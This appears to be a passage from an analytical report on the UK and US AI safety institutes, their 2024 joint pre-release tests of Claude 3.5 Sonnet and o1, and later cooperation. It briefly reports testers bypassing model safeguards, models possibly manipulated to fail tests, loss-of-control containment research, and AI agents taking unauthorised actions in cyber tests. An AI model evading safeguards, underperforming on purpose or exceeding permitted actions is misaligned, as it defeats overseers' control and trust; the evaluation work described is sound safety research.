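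By then the institute had evaluated 16 models, using several methods because no one test was enough. It ran automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions to get a quick reading of a model's abilities. Specialists in a particular threat then worked with the model in more depth. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials, the institute measured whether access to AI made people such as novices or computer science students better at potentially harmful tasks. These studies come closest to measuring what officials care about, since a model may answer questions about a dangerous subject well without being much help to a beginner.

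Leung and Ilott also wanted governments to agree in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable without protections. Testers could then warn governments as models approached those limits. This is more useful than a score alone, because it commits people to a response before a company has a finished product to sell.

Some of this could happen outside government. But Irving agreed with Kelly that testers need the expertise of national security officials. He also told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He said foreign officials were much more receptive when his institute presented its own research alongside that of independent groups such as METR than when those groups approached them alone.

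The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests, is the fullest example of the evidence Leung had in mind. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it rose from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Safeguards also improved. The time testers needed to find a general way round a model's protections grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they still found some way past the protections of every system.

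In the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung said the institute's job was "to cut through speculation with rigorous science". Repeated tests do this well, because a trend over two years is harder to dismiss than one impressive demonstration. But the government said the report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. The tests showed early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

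### Whether capability tests are enough

None of the three thinks that a good test result proves a model safe. Leung and Ilott wrote that their evaluations were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model's safety. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science was too young for certification and that automated tests alone could not support strong claims. Users can also make a model more capable after release by giving it new tools or further training. The institute said it was still far from being able to claim that its tests got nearly as much out of a model as a determined user could.

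Completing a dangerous task therefore shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't rule it out, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or someone may have manipulated the model to fail. The institute listed such manipulation as a concern for the future.

Even a perfect capability test could not always show whether a model is safe. If a model is too weak to cause severe harm, its aims hardly matter, and evidence of that weakness can be enough to call it safe. Once it is strong enough to cause such harm, its safety depends on whether protections would stop people from misusing it and whether it would do harm on its own. The rising scores that Leung presented in 2025 therefore make Irving's work on models' aims more urgent.

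Testers can study a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, for example by tempting it to misbehave. Irving objects that good behaviour in such tests may not last. All the evidence so far comes from models that people can still supervise fairly well, and he expects a sudden shift when models become much more capable than their supervisors. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems.

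Sparrow was a weak model from about 2022, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he does not want to rely on this. He and Amodei argued about the same question at a blackboard at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Tests of current models cannot settle their disagreement, because it is about models that do not yet exist.

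But Irving cannot yet offer officials an alternative to measurement. He says nobody can prove that any current method of supervising superintelligence would work, even in a simplified mathematical setting. Tests can at least find a weak safeguard in time for a company to fix it. Irving considers evaluations of dangerous capabilities important for preventing misuse. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that developers and testers can agree on the threat of misuse and try to break real defences. Loss of control is harder to test because experts disagree about whether and how it could happen. When his colleagues began to study ways of containing a model that might work against its developers, no company had such defences, so the researchers had to simulate them before attacking them.

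Leung's institute treated the two kinds of work as compatible. While she was its chief technology officer, its alignment team ran a £30 million programme called the Alignment Project. She and Irving differ mainly on what governments should do while the question of aims remains open. The trends report she presented made no policy recommendations. Irving thinks governments should press for a slowdown, and he told Tom Reed in June 2026 that it should begin now.

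## The joint tests of 2024 and the leaders' part in them

In November and December 2024 the two institutes reported on three joint exercises. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both commercial models, before release. They also ran a pilot with Singapore's institute on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. All three models are now long out of date, so the results matter mainly as evidence of how the institutes worked together.

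### The pilot on a public model

The memorandum promised at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and of the three exercises only the Llama pilot fits that description. The three institutes ran it in October and November, before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and their technical experts met every week. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading questions that sometimes had no answer in the text, and a 14-language test that only the Americans ran. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but that the institutes wanted to study the process of testing together.

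On the mathematics problems, the three teams used nearly the same method but got different scores. Singapore reported 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

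The reading scores differed even more, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones. The gap of more than nine points between the American and British scores for the same model is larger than most of the gaps between different models in the two pre-release tests.

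### Separate tests of unreleased models

For the other two exercises, the companies gave both institutes access to the models before release. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Each time, the institutes gave the company their findings before the release and published a report within a month afterwards. Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards, and both institutes could get round the ones they tested in most cases.

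The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), and called the work parallel testing. That describes the tests themselves fairly, since each institute chose its own tasks and reported its own scores. But the two teams worked together on methods, compared the new model with a shared set of existing ones and wrote a single technical report for each exercise.

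They also shared the basic design of their agents, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The software sends the model the task and a record of its actions so far. The model replies with a command, the software runs it in a virtual environment, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

Separate tests let the institutes examine more aspects of a model, but give them less chance to catch each other's mistakes. In the Llama pilot, the teams found the errors in their mathematics scores because they had all run the same benchmark. In the pre-release tests, the two institutes used different tasks, so they could not check a surprising British score against an American one.

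The public cannot make even a loose comparison in biology, because UK AISI withheld its results from both reports. It gave no reason, though the obvious explanation is that the subject is sensitive. The published American results come from multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but much worse on laboratory protocols. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted in their technical report on Sonnet that these tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons.

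### Reading the cyber scores

The main published results are below. The reference models are the existing ones that took the same tests.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US tasks in improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
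| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In both institutes' cyber tests, the model had to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. It had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

The American suite had 40 tasks from public hacking competitions, so each task was worth 2.5 percentage points. If the scores are simple counts, Sonnet solved 13 tasks and the best reference model solved 14. The standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of tasks, was a little over seven points, or about three tasks. A one-task gap is therefore no evidence that either model was better.

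o1 solved 18 tasks, four more than the best reference model. With standard errors of about eight points on each score, that gap could also be chance if the models had faced different tasks. But they all faced the same ones, and o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. This is better evidence of an improvement than the headline percentages, though it is narrow. According to the technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the model solved one of those three tasks in all ten attempts, another in three and the last only once.

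UK AISI had 47 tasks. Its own specialists and outside experts had written 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that a model had seen them in training. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it required. In November, 14 tasks were rated "apprentice", the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience. Sonnet's score of 36 per cent corresponds to five of these tasks and the best reference model's 29 per cent to four, so the gap was again a single task.

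The two institutes' cyber tests gave opposite results for both models. Sonnet was slightly behind on the American tasks and slightly ahead on the British ones, while o1 was ahead on the American tasks and behind on the British ones. A government with only one set of results could easily have drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

### Why the reference scores moved

In the December tests of o1, the best reference model on the British apprentice-level tasks was the upgraded Sonnet, which had been the new model in November and was now on the market. It scored 46 per cent, although no model in the November comparison had scored above 36.

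But Sonnet's own score had also risen by ten points in a month, to 46 per cent. The December report counts 13 apprentice-level tasks instead of 14, but this explains only a small part of the rise, since five successes out of 13 would be 38 per cent. To reach 46 per cent, Sonnet had to solve six, probably including one that it had failed before. A model's answers vary at random between attempts, so chance alone could explain one extra success. The testers had also changed their agents for the o1 exercise, and in November they had tested a pre-release version of Sonnet.

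Sonnet's score also changed on the American tasks, rising from 13 solved to 14. In machine learning, Sonnet scored 57 per cent in November, but the best reference model in December scored only 49. If the Americans included Sonnet among the December reference models, its score had fallen by at least eight points.

There is also some doubt about o1's apprentice-level score, and the model may not have trailed Sonnet on these tasks. The results section of the technical report puts the score at 36 per cent, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but the summary at the start of the report's cyber chapter puts it at 46 per cent, level with Sonnet. Six tasks out of 13 is 46 per cent, whereas no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36 per cent. The report also gives 36 per cent as o1's score on a narrower group of vulnerability-discovery tasks, so the figure may have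 been copied from there by mistake. This isn't conclusive, because a few other British percentages don't match whole numbers of tasks either.

The comparison was probably unfair to o1. The version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they had to adjust their agents to help it recover from errors. In November, by contrast, they had tuned their agents to work especially well with Sonnet, to avoid underestimating it. o1's worst result, 50 per cent against 67 on British software engineering tasks, may partly reflect its trouble with tools. The institutes warned that their scores did not reliably rank models.

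### What each leader can be shown to have done

NIST's accounts of the two pre-release tests credit expert staff at both institutes without naming anyone, so any evidence of each leader's influence has to come from other sources.

Kelly has the strongest claim to credit for the joint tests. In July 2024 she told CSIS that her institute would start testing models before release that year. The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic released a model that her staff had already tested. Insurance Journal lists those agreements among the work she oversaw. Without them, the US institute would not have taken part in the tests. The British testing did not depend on her in the same way, since Hogarth had reported pre-deployment testing in February, before the memorandum existed.

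She also described to CSIS how the partnership saved her institute work by letting her team use the British institute's evaluation suites, many of them shared through Inspect. Inspect is software for building and running tests of language models, including tests in which the model uses tools or another model grades the answers. The British institute released it as open-source software in April 2024.

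The technical reports support her account. US AISI adapted its public cyber tasks to run on Inspect, and did the same with its machine-learning tasks for the Sonnet exercise. In the Llama pilot, the institutes used Inspect alongside a second testing platform, Moonshot. Shared software makes it much easier for one team to inspect and rerun another's test, although the pilot showed that it does not guarantee equal scores. US AISI's use of Inspect is the clearest case in the partnership's 2024 work of one institute's work becoming part of the other's.

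The evidence linking Kelly to the pilot is more circumstantial. She had hoped for joint tests of open-source models, and in November the network presented one at the meeting she had planned. She probably helped bring it about, though the network's report credits the three institutes rather than any individual.

Christiano's influence is harder to establish. It is reasonable to infer that he helped design the American tests, but not that any particular choice was his. When Allen told Kelly he had once wondered who in the US government was qualified to test these models, she cited Christiano's work on human feedback and the experts she was hiring from leading safety labs, so his hiring is a documented part of how she built the team. The tests also fit his job description, which put national security first. For the o1 exercise, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity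 and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with the biology tests. But that arrangement fits Kelly's plan to draw on expertise across government just as well, and Tabassi's duties also included evaluations.

The pre-release tests show little sign of his or Irving's own research, though either may have helped shape them. They measured what the models could do and, for Sonnet, how well its safeguards held, but not whether a model would pursue aims of its own. The closest link is to Irving's work on safety cases. Five days before the Sonnet report, UK AISI published a document that the AI Security Institute describes as a template for part of a safety case. It covers the argument that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities, and scores like those in the joint reports would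 be natural evidence for that argument. The joint reports did not make it, so Irving's safety-case work seems to have proceeded in parallel with the tests.

Leung was responsible for the technical programme behind the British half of the tests, so she very likely had some influence on them. She is harder to credit with Inspect, which the institute released about a month before announcing her as chief technology officer, though she was already on its staff. Hogarth's documented contribution came even earlier, when he recruited many of the researchers who made British testing possible. There is no public record of him helping to choose the tasks or interpret the scores.

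### The partnership after February 2025

Kelly left seven weeks after the o1 report came out, so what happened next gives a rough idea of how much the joint work depended on her. Later that month, citing press reports, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the American institute was "effectively done for". It survived, and the administration renamed it CAISI in June.

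After its change of name, the British institute kept studying AI's effects on society, publishing research on persuasion by chatbots and on whether they misinform voters. Joint testing changed more. The institute's list of publications contains no joint report with the Americans on the capabilities of an unreleased model after the one on o1. This is consistent with Kelly having been important to those reports, but she left only two weeks after President Trump took office, so the change of government could also explain it.

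The two institutes continued to work together in other ways. In September 2025, CAISI said that its research and evaluations, done in partnership with the British institute, had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements (NIST, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, 2025).

The institutes again divided the work at OpenAI. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, usually meeting the company's staff about once a week, and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards before and after release. One finding led Anthropic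 to redesign the safeguards instead of just patching a flaw, the company reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

This was more useful to the companies than the 2024 tests appear to have been. The institutes had months instead of a short window before release, and they could see how a company responded and test again. The companies have an interest in presenting their cooperation with governments favourably, but the British institute also said, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that its tests had benefited from deeper access.

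In July 2026 the institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unlike the 2024 reports, this one gives a single set of results for both institutes. It also matches the memorandum's promise more closely than the Llama pilot did, because only the two partners took part.

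The partnership's technical work could therefore continue without Kelly. There is less evidence about whether it needed the other leaders, because most of them still held posts at the institutes in 2026.

Access to unreleased models proved more fragile. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents, mostly running the previous Mythos model, took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, which may partly explain the refusal, though Ticong found no confirmed reason.

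Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The journalist Ross Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that, according to a senior US official, this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In 2024 both institutes had tested Sonnet and o1 before release. Under the policy the official described, Britain can test a model before release only if the Americans finish early enough, however well the technical teams work together. In October the British institute still counted its American counterpart among its technical partners in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), apparently under yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
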